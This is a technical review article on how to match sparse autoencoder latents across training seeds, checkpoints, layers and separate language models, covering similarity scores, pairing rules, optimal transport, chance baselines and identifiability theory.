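# Matching sparse autoencoder features across training checkpoints and across models

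## What is being matched, and why it needs matching

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites that activity, a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning, as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Many entries are active on something recognizable, such as Arabic script or legal citations. SAEs are a common tool in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks compute their outputs. Matching means deciding whether an entry in one dictionary represents the same thing as an entry in another. The problem comes up whenever someone trains a second SAE, trains the underlying model further, or switches to a different model.

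### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers. The values in these vectors on a given input are the model's activations. Most current language models are transformers, and much of the work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in transformers concerns the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines the residual stream as the sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer reads from this sum through a linear map and adds its output back in.

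Many neurons respond to unrelated things, so a single neuron is often a poor unit to study. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property the model represents, such as "this text is in French".

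In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect by training small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon. Sharing dimensions this way causes interference, because a readout along one direction also picks up a little of its neighbours. Rare features are seldom active together, so interference stays low. Large models also have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension of the space.

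### The autoencoder

If features are directions, and there are more of them than coordinates, then finding them means finding a dictionary of directions from which a few at a time can rebuild each activation vector. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Bricken's group both used SAEs for this. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, an SAE with $n$ latents takes an activation vector $x$ with $d$ entries and computes

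$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The first equation is the encoder. Each of the $n$ rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives one number, and the ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. The second is the decoder, which multiplies each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ by the matching entry of $z$ and adds the results to form the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. A latent consists of an encoder row, an activation value $z_i$ and a decoder column, which is called its decoder direction. Usually $n$ is much larger than $d$. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, and Gao and colleagues trained one of 16 million latents on GPT-4.

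With so many latents, good reconstruction is easy unless something limits how many can be active at once. The older method adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the activation values times a constant $\lambda$, which the researcher tunes. It pushes unneeded activations to zero, but it also shrinks the needed ones. A TopK SAE drops the penalty, keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the number of active latents directly. In Gao and colleagues' tests, TopK reconstructed activations better than the ReLU version at the same sparsity, and the gap grew with scale. Neither loss measures whether a latent means anything or whether a second training run would learn it again.

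### A latent is a measurement, and a feature is what it may measure

Papers in this field often call the learned units "features", which obscures the question of whether those units capture properties of the model. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) calls a learned encoder-decoder component a latent, and uses "feature" for a property of the model that a latent may capture. Features are harder to define. *Toy Models of Superposition* considers three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, or any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. The paper leans towards the last without committing to it. That definition assumes that features recur from network to network, which is what matching studies test.

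Nobody has a list of a trained model's true features, so researchers judge an SAE indirectly, for instance by how well a written description of a latent predicts when it fires. These scores can mislead. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several such tests.

Suppose an engineer finds that latent 500 of an SAE fires on base64, a scheme for writing binary data as ordinary characters. She labels the latent "base64" and flags every prompt on which it fires, because encoded text can slip past a word filter. Bricken and colleagues list such monitoring among the uses of a good decomposition. The developer then trains the model for another month. The engineer can keep the old SAE, whose encoder now receives activations unlike those it was fitted to, or train a new one. She attached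 the label to a latent but wants it to follow the feature, so in either case she has to check that the label still identifies the base64 feature.

### Numbers and coordinates carry no shared meaning

If a researcher trains a new SAE, its latent 500 will almost certainly represent something different from latent 500 in the old one, because the order of the latents is arbitrary. Latents 500 and 7 of a trained SAE can be exchanged by swapping their encoder rows, their entries in $b_{\text{enc}}$ and their decoder columns. The SAE still computes the same function with the same loss, because the reconstruction is a sum and doesn't depend on the order of its terms. This also holds with TopK, which selects latents by size and ignores position. An SAE with $n$ distinct latents therefore has $n!$ equivalent orderings, and the random seed of the training run determines which one it produces. *Sparse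 Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) illustrates this with a "shuffled" SAE, whose weights look different but whose contents are identical.

A ReLU SAE has a second symmetry. Multiplying a latent's encoder row and bias by a positive number, and dividing its decoder column by the same number, also leaves the function unchanged. Training recipes remove this symmetry by fixing every decoder column at length one. No comparable convention exists for the order of latents, so anyone comparing two SAEs has to search for matching pairs. The search can also fail to find a match, as it did for most latents in Paulo and Belrose's test on Llama 3 8B.

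When both SAEs are trained on the same layer of the same model, their decoder directions lie in the same space, so a researcher can measure the angle between them. This comparison fails across independently trained models, sometimes simply because their activation vectors have different numbers of entries, which leaves the angle undefined. For example, *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compares Pythia-70m, whose activation vectors have 512 entries, with Pythia-160m, whose vectors have 768.

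Two models could hold identical features in unrelated directions, even if their residual streams have the same dimension. Elhage et al. (2021) point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, leaves the model's behavior unchanged. In practice the coordinates are not perfectly arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that some are special and tentatively attributed this to the Adam optimizer, which rescales each coordinate separately when it updates the weights. But that gives no reason to expect coordinate 12 of one model to correspond to coordinate 12 of another.

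### Four comparisons

How much of this trouble a study faces depends on what it holds fixed.

| Comparison | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, new SAE | The SAE's seed, sometimes also its width or sparsity | The language model, its activations and their coordinates |
| Successive checkpoints of one training run | The model's weights; the SAE too, if researchers train a fresh one each time | The architecture and the run, so that each checkpoint grows out of the one before |
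| Base model and fine-tuned model | The model's weights, through further training on new data; the SAE too, if retrained | The architecture and the starting weights |
| Independently trained models | The weights and the SAE, often also the architecture, size and training data | The text that researchers feed to both models |

The comparison on an unchanged model is a control for the others, because any mismatch must come from the SAEs or the matching procedure. Between successive checkpoints, a mismatch can also come from changes in the model. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026), for example, trains a new TopK SAE with 32 active latents per token at every checkpoint and layer, then links latents at neighbouring checkpoints whose activations correlate. If a latent has no match, the model may have dropped the feature, or the new SAE may have divided the same activations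 differently.

The obvious alternative is to train one SAE and apply it everywhere, but this has its own drawbacks. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tries both approaches on the unembedding matrix of Pythia-160M, the weights that turn the final activations into scores for the next token. An SAE fitted to the last snapshot fails on early ones. Thirty-two SAEs, one per snapshot, each reconstruct their own snapshot, but they need many more active latents, and those latents share no numbering across SAEs. The same choice arises with a base model and its fine-tuned version, which are usually separated by less training. An SAE can't be reused across independently trained models without some map between their activation spaces.

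### Splitting, merging and absorption

Even a perfect search cannot pair features that have no counterpart. Two dictionaries may represent the same information but divide it into different features.

Splitting means that several latents in one dictionary share the role of a single latent in another. The engineer's base64 latent is a real case. Bricken and colleagues found one latent in their dictionary of 512 that seemed to fire on all base64 text. In their dictionary of 4,096 they found three: one fired more on letters, one fired more on digits, and one fired on base64 strings that decode to ASCII text. A monitor moved to the closest of the three would miss much of what it used to catch, even though the model had not changed.

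Merging is the reverse of splitting. The larger dictionary's latents for base64 letters, digits and encoded text become one latent in the smaller dictionary. Splitting and merging can both happen between the same two dictionaries, and Bricken and colleagues describe the refinement from smaller to larger dictionaries as more complex than a tree.

Absorption is harder to notice. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studied an SAE on Gemma-2-2B in which latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S, but does not fire on the word "short". Latent 1085 fires there instead, and its decoder direction contains a small "starts with S" component. This component is only about a fifth as large as in latent 6510, but latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so the total contribution is similar. Removing latent 1085's contribution made the model worse at naming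 the first letter, but if the "starts with S" component was taken out of that contribution first, removing the rest had no significant effect.

This happens because SAEs are trained to be sparse. The word "short" always starts with S, so an SAE that folds the general "starts with S" feature into the specific latent for "short" can represent the word with one active latent instead of two, with no loss in reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, several hundred in all. This matters for matching because a general latent can keep its direction and apparent meaning from one dictionary to the next but fail to activate on a different set of exceptions.

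### What "the same feature" can mean across models

Universality, the claim that different models learn the same features, is older than SAEs. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers from different seeds and paired neurons between networks by how closely their activations correlated. They faced the same permutation problem, since the neurons in a layer have no fixed order either. Some neurons had near-perfect counterparts in the other network, while others had none. Several versions of the claim have appeared since, and they differ in what must agree between models.

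The most literal form of matching requires two features to have the same direction. This makes sense only if their dictionaries share a space, or if someone has fitted a map from one space to the other.

A form of agreement that applies more widely requires two latents to be active on the same tokens and to a similar degree. Both models must be run on the same text and their tokens must line up, so Lan and colleagues compare models that tokenize text the same way. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that even when two SAEs both reconstruct perfectly, a pair of latents can have identical directions but never fire together, or perpendicular directions but identical firing patterns. Splitting causes a milder mismatch between direction and firing. In their idealised model of splitting, a latent whose activity divides equally among four successors has a firing similarity of only 0.5 with each, even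 though all five have the same direction.

One can also require two networks to share the same subspaces rather than the same individual units. Li and colleagues give the example of one network that covers the range of human faces with six filters and another that uses five. One-to-one pairing leaves the sixth filter with an unrelated partner, even though the two groups span the same space. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) builds a theory on this idea, treating two groups of neurons as equivalent when a linear map plus a constant turns one group's activations into the other's. Lan and colleagues test a related claim for SAEs, that the latents of two models have similar geometric relations to one another even where the individual latents differ.

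The remaining form requires the two latents to have the same effects, meaning that changing either one shifts its model's output in a similar way. Latents with similar firing patterns can seem to have different effects, depending on which outputs the test counts. Bricken and colleagues report two latents, from separately trained models, that both fire on an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations, with a correlation of 0.98. Their direct effects on the scores of possible next tokens, however, correlate negatively. Both latents strongly promote the full stop that comes next in the citation, and the negative correlation comes from small effects on tokens that were implausible anyway.

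*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting both how many matched pairs have similar decoder directions and how many pass a test on the model's output. In its experiments on DINOv2, an image model, the share of pairs that pass the output test rises from layer 6 to layer 11. The paper leaves open whether a label such as "base64", given to one latent in a passing pair, also fits the other.

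## Comparing two latents and pairing two dictionaries

To match two dictionaries, a researcher scores how similar each latent in one is to each latent in the other, uses a rule to pair latents based on those scores, and discards pairs that score below a cutoff. These choices vary between papers, so a claim that half the latents of one SAE also appear in another means little unless the score, rule and cutoff are given.

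### Scoring one pair

The score that takes the least compute is the decoder cosine. Since decoder directions have length one, it is their dot product, $s_{\text{dec}}(j,k) = \langle d_j, d_k\rangle$. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Computing it for all pairs takes one matrix multiplication and no text. However, the two SAEs must share a space. The score can still be computed between separately trained models with the same dimension, but it is meaningless there.

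The encoder cosine applies the same formula to unit-length encoder rows and has the same requirement. Paulo and Belrose compute both scores for two SAEs on Pythia-160M and find that the scores are strongly correlated. When a latent's partner differs between the two scores, both scores are usually low. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) matches latents between layers of Gemma 2. In that setting, matching on decoder weights alone worked about as well as using both encoder and decoder weights, while encoder weights alone gave poor pairs.

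Activation correlation needs no shared space, only the two latents' firing patterns on the same text. Writing $z_j$ for the activation value of latent $j$ and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over tokens, the uncentred version is

$$\rho_{\text{act}}(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_j z_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]\;\mathbb{E}[z_k^2]}}.$$

The uncentred score lies between 0 and 1, because activation values are never negative. Pearson correlation, the centred version, first subtracts each latent's mean. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) uses it on a million tokens to compare Pythia-160M with Mamba, a non-transformer language model. The two versions differ noticeably only for latents that fire often. If two latents each fire on half of all tokens, independently and at constant strength, the uncentred score is 0.5 and the centred score is 0. If each instead fires on one token in a thousand,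 the uncentred score is 0.001, so centring hardly matters. Both versions are undefined for a latent that never fires in the sample.

A coarser option is to treat each latent as on or off, ignoring how strongly it fires. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) do this in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* and compare latents by F1 score, which is high only if one latent is on nearly everywhere the other is and almost nowhere else.

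Causal similarity compares effects on the model's output. Let $F$ be the part of the model that turns the activation vector $x$ into an output, such as the scores for the next token. Removing latent $j$ changes that output by

$$e_j(x) = F\big(x - z_j d_j\big) - F(x),$$

and the causal similarity of two latents is the cosine between these changes, with the products and squared lengths averaged over inputs. It is the most expensive score, since the later layers have to run again for every latent and every input. It is undefined if removing a latent changes nothing, and between two models it also requires outputs that correspond, such as scores over the same vocabulary.

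### Direction, firing and effect can disagree

Suvorikova and colleagues use a two-latent example to prove that latents can point in the same direction yet never fire on the same input. Suppose every activation vector is a multiple $z$ of one fixed direction $g$. A dictionary can reconstruct every vector exactly with two latents that both point along $g$, where one fires with strength $z$ when $z$ is at most 2 and the other does so when $z$ is above 2. If two SAEs both have this dictionary, the low-$z$ latent of the first and the high-$z$ latent of the second have a decoder cosine of 1 and an activation similarity of 0.

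For the opposite case, let every activation vector be $z(g_1 + g_2)$, with $g_1$ and $g_2$ perpendicular. One latent adds $z g_1$ and the other adds $z g_2$. Their activations are always equal, so their activation similarity is 1, but their decoder cosine is 0.

The first construction is somewhat artificial. A ReLU encoder whose output rises along $g$ can't switch off once $z$ passes 2, so the proof allows any non-negative function as an activation. The result rules out inferring one score from the other, but it doesn't establish how far apart the two scores are in trained SAEs.

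Causal similarity combines both kinds of information, at least in a simplified setting. For a small change, the effect of removing latent $j$ is roughly $-z_j J d_j$, where the Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of rates at which each output responds to each entry of the activation vector. Suvorikova and colleagues assume that $J$ is the same for every input. It then comes out of the averages, and the linearised causal similarity splits into two factors:

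$$s^{\text{lin}}_{\text{caus}}(j,k) = \rho_{\text{act}}(j,k)\cdot\cos\big(Jd_j,\,Jd_k\big).$$

The second factor is at most 1 in size, so the causal similarity of two latents can't exceed the similarity of their activations. If they never fire together, their causal similarity is 0 whatever their directions.

The formula depends on the angle between the two decoder directions after $J$ has acted on them, not on the decoder cosine, and the two can be very different. Suppose two directions share a large component that doesn't affect the output, and each also has a small component that does, equal in size but opposite in sign. If the small component is a tenth the size of the large one, the decoder cosine is 0.98, but the two latents push the output in exactly opposite directions. Perpendicular directions can also have identical effects, if $J$ maps both to the same output.

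The assumption of a constant Jacobian holds when everything after the SAE is linear, but in a transformer the attention, normalization and nonlinear layers make $J$ depend on the input. The factorisation then fails, and the limit on similarity involves a version of $\rho_{\text{act}}$ that weights each input by how strongly the output responds there. Removing a latent outright may also be too large a change for a linear approximation. A high decoder cosine or activation correlation can therefore suggest that two latents have the same effect on the model's output, but only an intervention on the model tests this.

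### Turning scores into pairs

Suppose dictionary A has two latents, dictionary B has two, and a researcher has scored all four combinations.

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

The nearest-neighbour rule gives each latent in A its highest-scoring partner in B. Here both A1 and A2 go to B1, and B2 is left out. Starting from B instead, both B1 and B2 go to A1. The rule is therefore asymmetric, which is why Wang and colleagues report results in both directions. Requiring each latent to be the other's nearest neighbour leaves only the pair A1–B1.

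One-to-one assignment uses each latent at most once and maximizes the total score. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment without trying every possible one. In the example, it pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 0.80 + 0.85 = 1.65, because the alternative gives only 0.90 + 0.10 = 1.00. A1 is therefore not paired with B1, even though that pair has the highest score in the table. This is sensible if each latent has its own counterpart, but misleading if A1 and A2 are both fragments of B1. With a cutoff of 0.82, both latents in A have a match under nearest neighbour, but only A2 has one under the Hungarian algorithm.

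The Hungarian algorithm also takes more computation than nearest-neighbour matching. Two dictionaries of 131,072 latents each have about 17 billion pairwise scores. Nearest-neighbour matching can process these in batches and keep only the best partner for each latent, while one-to-one assignment has to consider all the latents together. The extra computation may change little in practice. Paulo and Belrose found that for the vast majority of latents, the Hungarian partner scored the same as the nearest neighbour, and the share of matched latents was essentially the same under both rules.

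Neither rule can record that a latent corresponds partly to one counterpart and partly to another. Optimal transport can. Suvorikova and colleagues give each latent a weight equal to its activation energy, the average of $z_j^2$, scaled so that each dictionary's weights sum to 1. A transport plan $P$ then moves the weight of dictionary A onto dictionary B, where $P_{jk}$ is the amount that goes from latent $j$ to latent $k$. Each row of $P$ must add up to the weight $a_j$ of a latent in A, and each column to the weight $b_k$ of a latent in B. Among all such plans they choose the one that minimizes

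$$\sum_{j,k} c_{jk}P_{jk} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P\,\|\,a b^{\top}\big), \qquad c_{jk} = 2\big(1-\rho_{\text{act}}(j,k)\big).$$

The first term penalizes moving weight between dissimilar latents. The second penalizes plans that differ from an even spread over all of B, which makes the solution unique and quick to compute. The constant $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of this second penalty.

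With equal weights and no second term, optimal transport gives the same matching as the Hungarian algorithm. Suppose instead that A1 carries 80% of A's energy and A2 carries 20%, while B1 and B2 each carry half of B's. The optimal plan sends all of A2 to B1 and splits A1, with five eighths going to B2 and three eighths to B1. This matches A1 to two latents in known proportions, which is useful when a latent has split.

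The proportions also depend on which latent's total weight they are measured against. In the SAEs that Suvorikova and colleagues trained on TinyStories-1M, a very small language model, one latent fires mainly on "mom", "dad" and "my", and so does a latent from another seed. The plan sends almost 99% of the first latent's weight to the second, but this makes up only 55% of the second latent's weight.

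The drawback is that the result depends on the constant $\varepsilon$. When one of these SAEs is compared with itself, the plan puts nearly all the weight on identical latents at $\varepsilon = 0.10$, but only 69% at 0.30 and 21% at 0.60. A dictionary can therefore appear to differ from itself, so a transport cost needs to be reported with a self-comparison.

Suvorikova and colleagues also scored the same TinyStories SAEs with the simpler methods. The five SAEs had 64 latents each and differed only in seed. The researchers averaged the scores over all ten pairs on two sets of stories.

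| Score and pairing rule | Family stories | Animal stories |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine, Hungarian, mean | 0.408 | 0.408 |
| Decoder cosine, nearest neighbour, mean | 0.435 | 0.435 |
| Decoder cosine, share of latents at 0.7 or above | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Uncentred activation, Hungarian, mean | 0.570 | 0.570 |
| Uncentred activation, nearest neighbour, mean | 0.625 | 0.626 |
| Uncentred activation, share of latents at 0.7 or above | 28.7% | 30.9% |
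| Centred activation, Hungarian, mean | 0.476 | 0.477 |

Changing the pairing rule shifts the averages by a few hundredths, but changing the score raises the share of matched latents from about 1% to about 30% for the same SAEs. Part of that gap comes from the uncentred formula, since 16 of the 64 latents are active on each token and some overlap is inevitable. The gap may be smaller for larger SAEs, which are much sparser.

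### Cutoffs, chance and rare latents

The usual cutoff for cosines is 0.7. Paulo and Belrose call a latent shared if matching by encoder and matching by decoder give it the same partner, with both cosines at least 0.7. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) requires only a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. It trains several SAEs from different seeds, takes one as the anchor, and records for each of its latents the fraction of the other SAEs that contain a match. This is a nearest-neighbour test, so one latent in another SAE can match several in the anchor.

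A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so only about half of one vector's squared length lies along the other. At a looser cutoff of 0.5, the angle is 60 degrees and the proportion is a quarter.

A cutoff is easiest to defend when the scores fall into two groups with a gap between them. Paulo and Belrose found two such groups, one of close matches and one of latents paired with something unrelated. Balagansky and colleagues use squared distances between weights, whose typical size varies from one pair of layers to the next, so a cutoff chosen for one pair of layers doesn't carry over to another. With activation correlation, a fixed cutoff favours simple latents. Wang and colleagues found that pairs with a correlation near 1 mostly fire on single tokens, such as a punctuation mark or a word prefix. Pairs that respond to a more complex theme often scored between 0.3 and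 0.8, because the two latents responded to the same theme but differed in how strongly they fired on each example.

Any cutoff should also be well above what chance produces. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine within 0.04 of zero. But matching picks the best of many candidates, and the best of 32,768 random directions scores about 0.15, which is still far below a cutoff of 0.7. In the 64-dimensional TinyStories model, the best of 64 random directions scores about 0.3, so the nearest-neighbour average of 0.435 is much less impressive. Real decoder directions probably score higher by chance than random ones, since activations use some directions more than others.

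A fair baseline therefore has to repeat the search. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks* (2025), which aligns image networks with human similarity judgments, reports the best matching rate from 500 runs of its alignment procedure. For the baseline, it keeps the best of 500 random alignments and repeats this 1,000 times. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) does something similar when it looks for the latent whose average activation differs most between two groups of inputs. The largest difference was 31.55. Across 200 random reshufflings of the group labels, the largest difference averaged 1.43 and never came close to 31.55.

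*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* uses a weaker control. It gives each latent the partner that the search found for another latent, and none of these shuffled pairs passes its test on the model's output. This is good evidence that the test rejects arbitrary pairs, but weaker evidence about the search, because the study doesn't rerun the matching on shuffled data. For activation correlation, a stricter control would shuffle the documents that one model reads relative to the other, search again for every latent's best partner, and compare these maximum correlations with those from the unshuffled data.

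Coincidental overlap distorts similarity most for rare latents. If a latent fires on only one token in the sample, its uncentred similarity to a latent that fires equally strongly on that token and one other is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71. One shared token is therefore enough to pass the usual cutoff, and having tens of thousands of latents in a dictionary makes such coincidences more likely. Requiring a minimum number of firings avoids this but removes the latents that are hardest to match. Paulo and Belrose did not face this problem because they matched on weights. They found that the latents that fired least often were the ones with no counterpart under any other seed.

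Weighting by energy reduces the influence of rare latents but doesn't eliminate it. Suvorikova and colleagues sorted the latents of larger SAEs on three language models by their energy on neutral text. The weakest latents, which together held 10% of the energy, accounted for 28–40% of the transport cost between seeds, while the strongest, which together held half the energy, accounted for 16–29%.

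The choice of text matters for every score that uses activations. Suvorikova and colleagues found that on TinyStories-1M, all ten pairs of SAEs had a higher transport cost on family stories than on animal stories, by 2.6% on average. But with ten seeds on each of three larger models, the confidence intervals for the same difference all included zero. They also found that with five seeds, the choice of seeds contributed about twice as much uncertainty as the choice of documents, so adding text to a study with two or three SAEs would reduce only the smaller source of uncertainty.

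Using more text helps capture rare documents. If one document in a thousand strongly activates a latent, a sample of 768 documents will contain none of them about 46% of the time. An error bar computed by resampling the same documents can't reveal the omission.

### Matching across layers

Adjacent layers of one model are a useful intermediate case. Their residual streams have the same dimension and much of the same content, but the scale of the activations changes with depth. SAE Match, a method by Balagansky and colleagues, matches latents between the layers' SAEs without running any text through the model. It reorders one SAE's latents to minimize the total squared distance between the two sets of weights. For unit vectors, this is the same as maximizing the total cosine similarity.

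Balagansky and colleagues use SAEs with a JumpReLU activation, which sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold $\theta$. These thresholds grow with depth, along with the activations, so Balagansky and colleagues divide each latent's encoder row by its threshold and multiply its decoder direction by the same threshold. The SAE's output stays the same, but the length of a decoder direction now reflects the scale of its layer. This "folding" improved the matches, as rated by a language model that compared written descriptions of the paired latents. The method worked poorly in the early layers, where almost no pairs were rated as having the same meaning until around layer 10. The researchers suspect that the number of active latents varies too much between the SAEs in those layers.

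Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that trained these SAEs that they all started from the same random seed, and argue that SAE Match's good results probably depend on this. The shared seed did not leave the latents in the same order, since pairing them by number gave a high error. But it may have led the dictionaries to learn similar directions, so these results are weak evidence that SAE Match would work on SAEs with different seeds.

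Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, object to comparing decoder directions from different layers, because each SAE learned to rebuild a different set of activations. They instead describe each latent by the contexts in which it fires most strongly. They take the latent's top tokens, weight them by activation strength, and look up the activation vectors at those tokens in one layer, the reference space. Every latent becomes a weighted cloud of points in the same space, whichever layer it came from. They measure the distance between two latents as the least total movement needed to turn one cloud into the other, called the Wasserstein distance, and match each latent to its nearest neighbour. This method moves weight between the contexts of two latents, whereas Suvorikova and colleagues move it between latents.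 Two latents can be close even if their top tokens don't overlap, as long as the model represents those tokens similarly.

Cao and colleagues also give a condition for trusting a match. If sampling error shifts each distance by at most ε, it can't have changed which neighbour is nearest when the gap between the nearest and second-nearest distances is more than 2ε. Matches with a smaller gap can be flagged as uncertain.

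In the evaluation, a language model wrote a caption for each latent and judged whether the captions of matched latents agreed. The table gives the percentage of 100 sampled pairs that the model rated similar.

| Layers compared | Cao and colleagues | Decoder cosine | SAE Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68.2 | 66.2 | 55.6 |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 23.2 | 20.0 | 22.2 |
| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 17.2 | 12.4 | 10.0 |
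| Gemma-2-2B, 12 and 13 | 58.6 | 20.4 | 17.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 and 25 | 33.6 | 10.0 | 6.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 0 and 25 | 34.8 | 8.4 | 8.0 |

The advantage is large on Gemma and small on GPT-2. A likely reason is that the GPT-2 SAEs read the residual stream, which carries directions from layer to layer, while the Gemma SAEs read the outputs of single feedforward blocks, which are less likely to reuse the same directions. The evaluation also favours the new method somewhat, because the captions come from the tokens on which each latent fires, and the method compares those same tokens. When Cao and colleagues instead replaced latents with their matches and measured the model's prediction loss, the methods were almost tied. For layers 12 and 13 of Gemma, the loss was 2.74784 with the new method and 2.74774 with decoder cosine.

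Captions could also serve as the matching score. They need no shared space or common tokens, so they would work between any two models. But different latents can have the same caption. Gemma has many latents that respond to sums of two digits, and a caption such as "addition problems" fits all of them. Cao and colleagues used these latents for a harder test within a single layer. They plotted each latent's activation on all 100 sums of two single digits, which shows, for instance, whether it fires only when the first number is 5. Volunteers who didn't know which method had proposed each match ranked the candidates, and they placed the reference-space matches well above those of the other methods. The plots avoid the vagueness of captions, but the volunteers were still judging firing patterns, not how the latents affect the model's answer.

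## What theory and synthetic data say about recovering one dictionary

Latents can be matched across two SAEs only if both SAEs learned them. A statistical model is identifiable if enough data determine its parameters, apart from harmless symmetries. For a dictionary, these are the order and scale of its directions. If the dictionary were identifiable from activations, and training always found it, SAEs with different seeds would learn the same latents. A latent without a match at a later checkpoint would then point to a change in the language model.

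*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) defines SAEs as identifiable if two of them, trained separately on unlimited data, have nearly the same decoder directions and nearly the same activation values on almost every input, after their latents are matched in order and sign. Researchers can test this agreement on real models because they don't need a list of true features. If two SAEs disagree, at least one of them has missed the true features. Agreement doesn't prove that the latents are correct, since both SAEs could be wrong in the same way.

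### Spark and coherence

The activation values of all the latents on one input form its code. An input can have more than one code even when the dictionary is fixed. Take three directions in a plane:

$$d_1 = (1,0), \qquad d_2 = (0,1), \qquad d_3 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}(1,1).$$

The vector $(1,1)$ equals both $d_1 + d_2$ and $\sqrt2\,d_3$. An SAE that can use two latents per input can reconstruct it exactly either way, but an SAE limited to one latent has to use $d_3$.

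The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of directions, meaning a set in which some combination with at least one non-zero coefficient adds up to zero. In the example, any two directions are independent, but $d_1 + d_2 - \sqrt2\,d_3 = 0$, so the spark is 3. If each code has at most $m$ active latents, every code is unique when

$$\mathrm{spark}(D) > 2m.$$

To see why, suppose two different codes of this kind produce the same vector. Subtracting one from the other leaves a combination of at most $2m$ directions that adds up to zero, which is impossible if the spark is above $2m$. The example has a spark of 3, so it satisfies the condition for $m = 1$ but not for $m = 2$.

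Random directions easily satisfy the spark condition. In 768 dimensions, any 768 of them are almost certainly linearly independent, so the spark is 769. But a single pair of parallel latents reduces a dictionary's spark to 2, and computing the spark of a large dictionary is impractical. Spark also doesn't account for near-dependence, so two latents with a cosine of 0.999 count as fully independent.

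Mutual coherence, written $\mu$, is easier to compute and also reflects whether directions are nearly parallel. It is the largest absolute cosine between any two directions in the dictionary, and codes are unique if $\mu(2m-1) < 1$. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) gives a looser condition, $\mu(m-1) < 1$, but this is too weak to guarantee uniqueness. The three directions above have a coherence of 0.71, so they satisfy it for $m = 2$, yet $(1,1)$ still has two codes.

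Nelson and colleagues train SAEs that have 4,096 latents in 768 dimensions, with 40 latents active at a time. For these SAEs, the correct condition requires a coherence below 0.013, but no set of 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions can have a coherence below about 0.033. Coherence therefore can't guarantee unique codes for any SAE of this size and sparsity, though the codes may still be unique.

### From unique codes to a unique dictionary

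In practice the SAE has to learn its dictionary as well as the codes. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) adapts a theorem from dictionary learning to this case. The theorem applies to two dictionaries of $n$ latents that both satisfy the spark condition and reconstruct the same data exactly with at most $k$ active latents per input. If the data contain a certain set of $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ feature combinations, the two dictionaries must be the same up to order and scale. The set has 940,800 members for 16 latents with three active, and more than $10^{194}$ for 4,096 latents with 40 active. Smaller samples may be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

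Song and colleagues argue that TopK training leads to these conditions. TopK fixes the number of active latents, and the loss pushes the reconstruction error towards zero. For the spark condition, they rely on a "round-trip property", which requires the encoder to recover each sparse code from the vector the decoder produces. The spark condition then follows because the encoder returns only one code for each vector.

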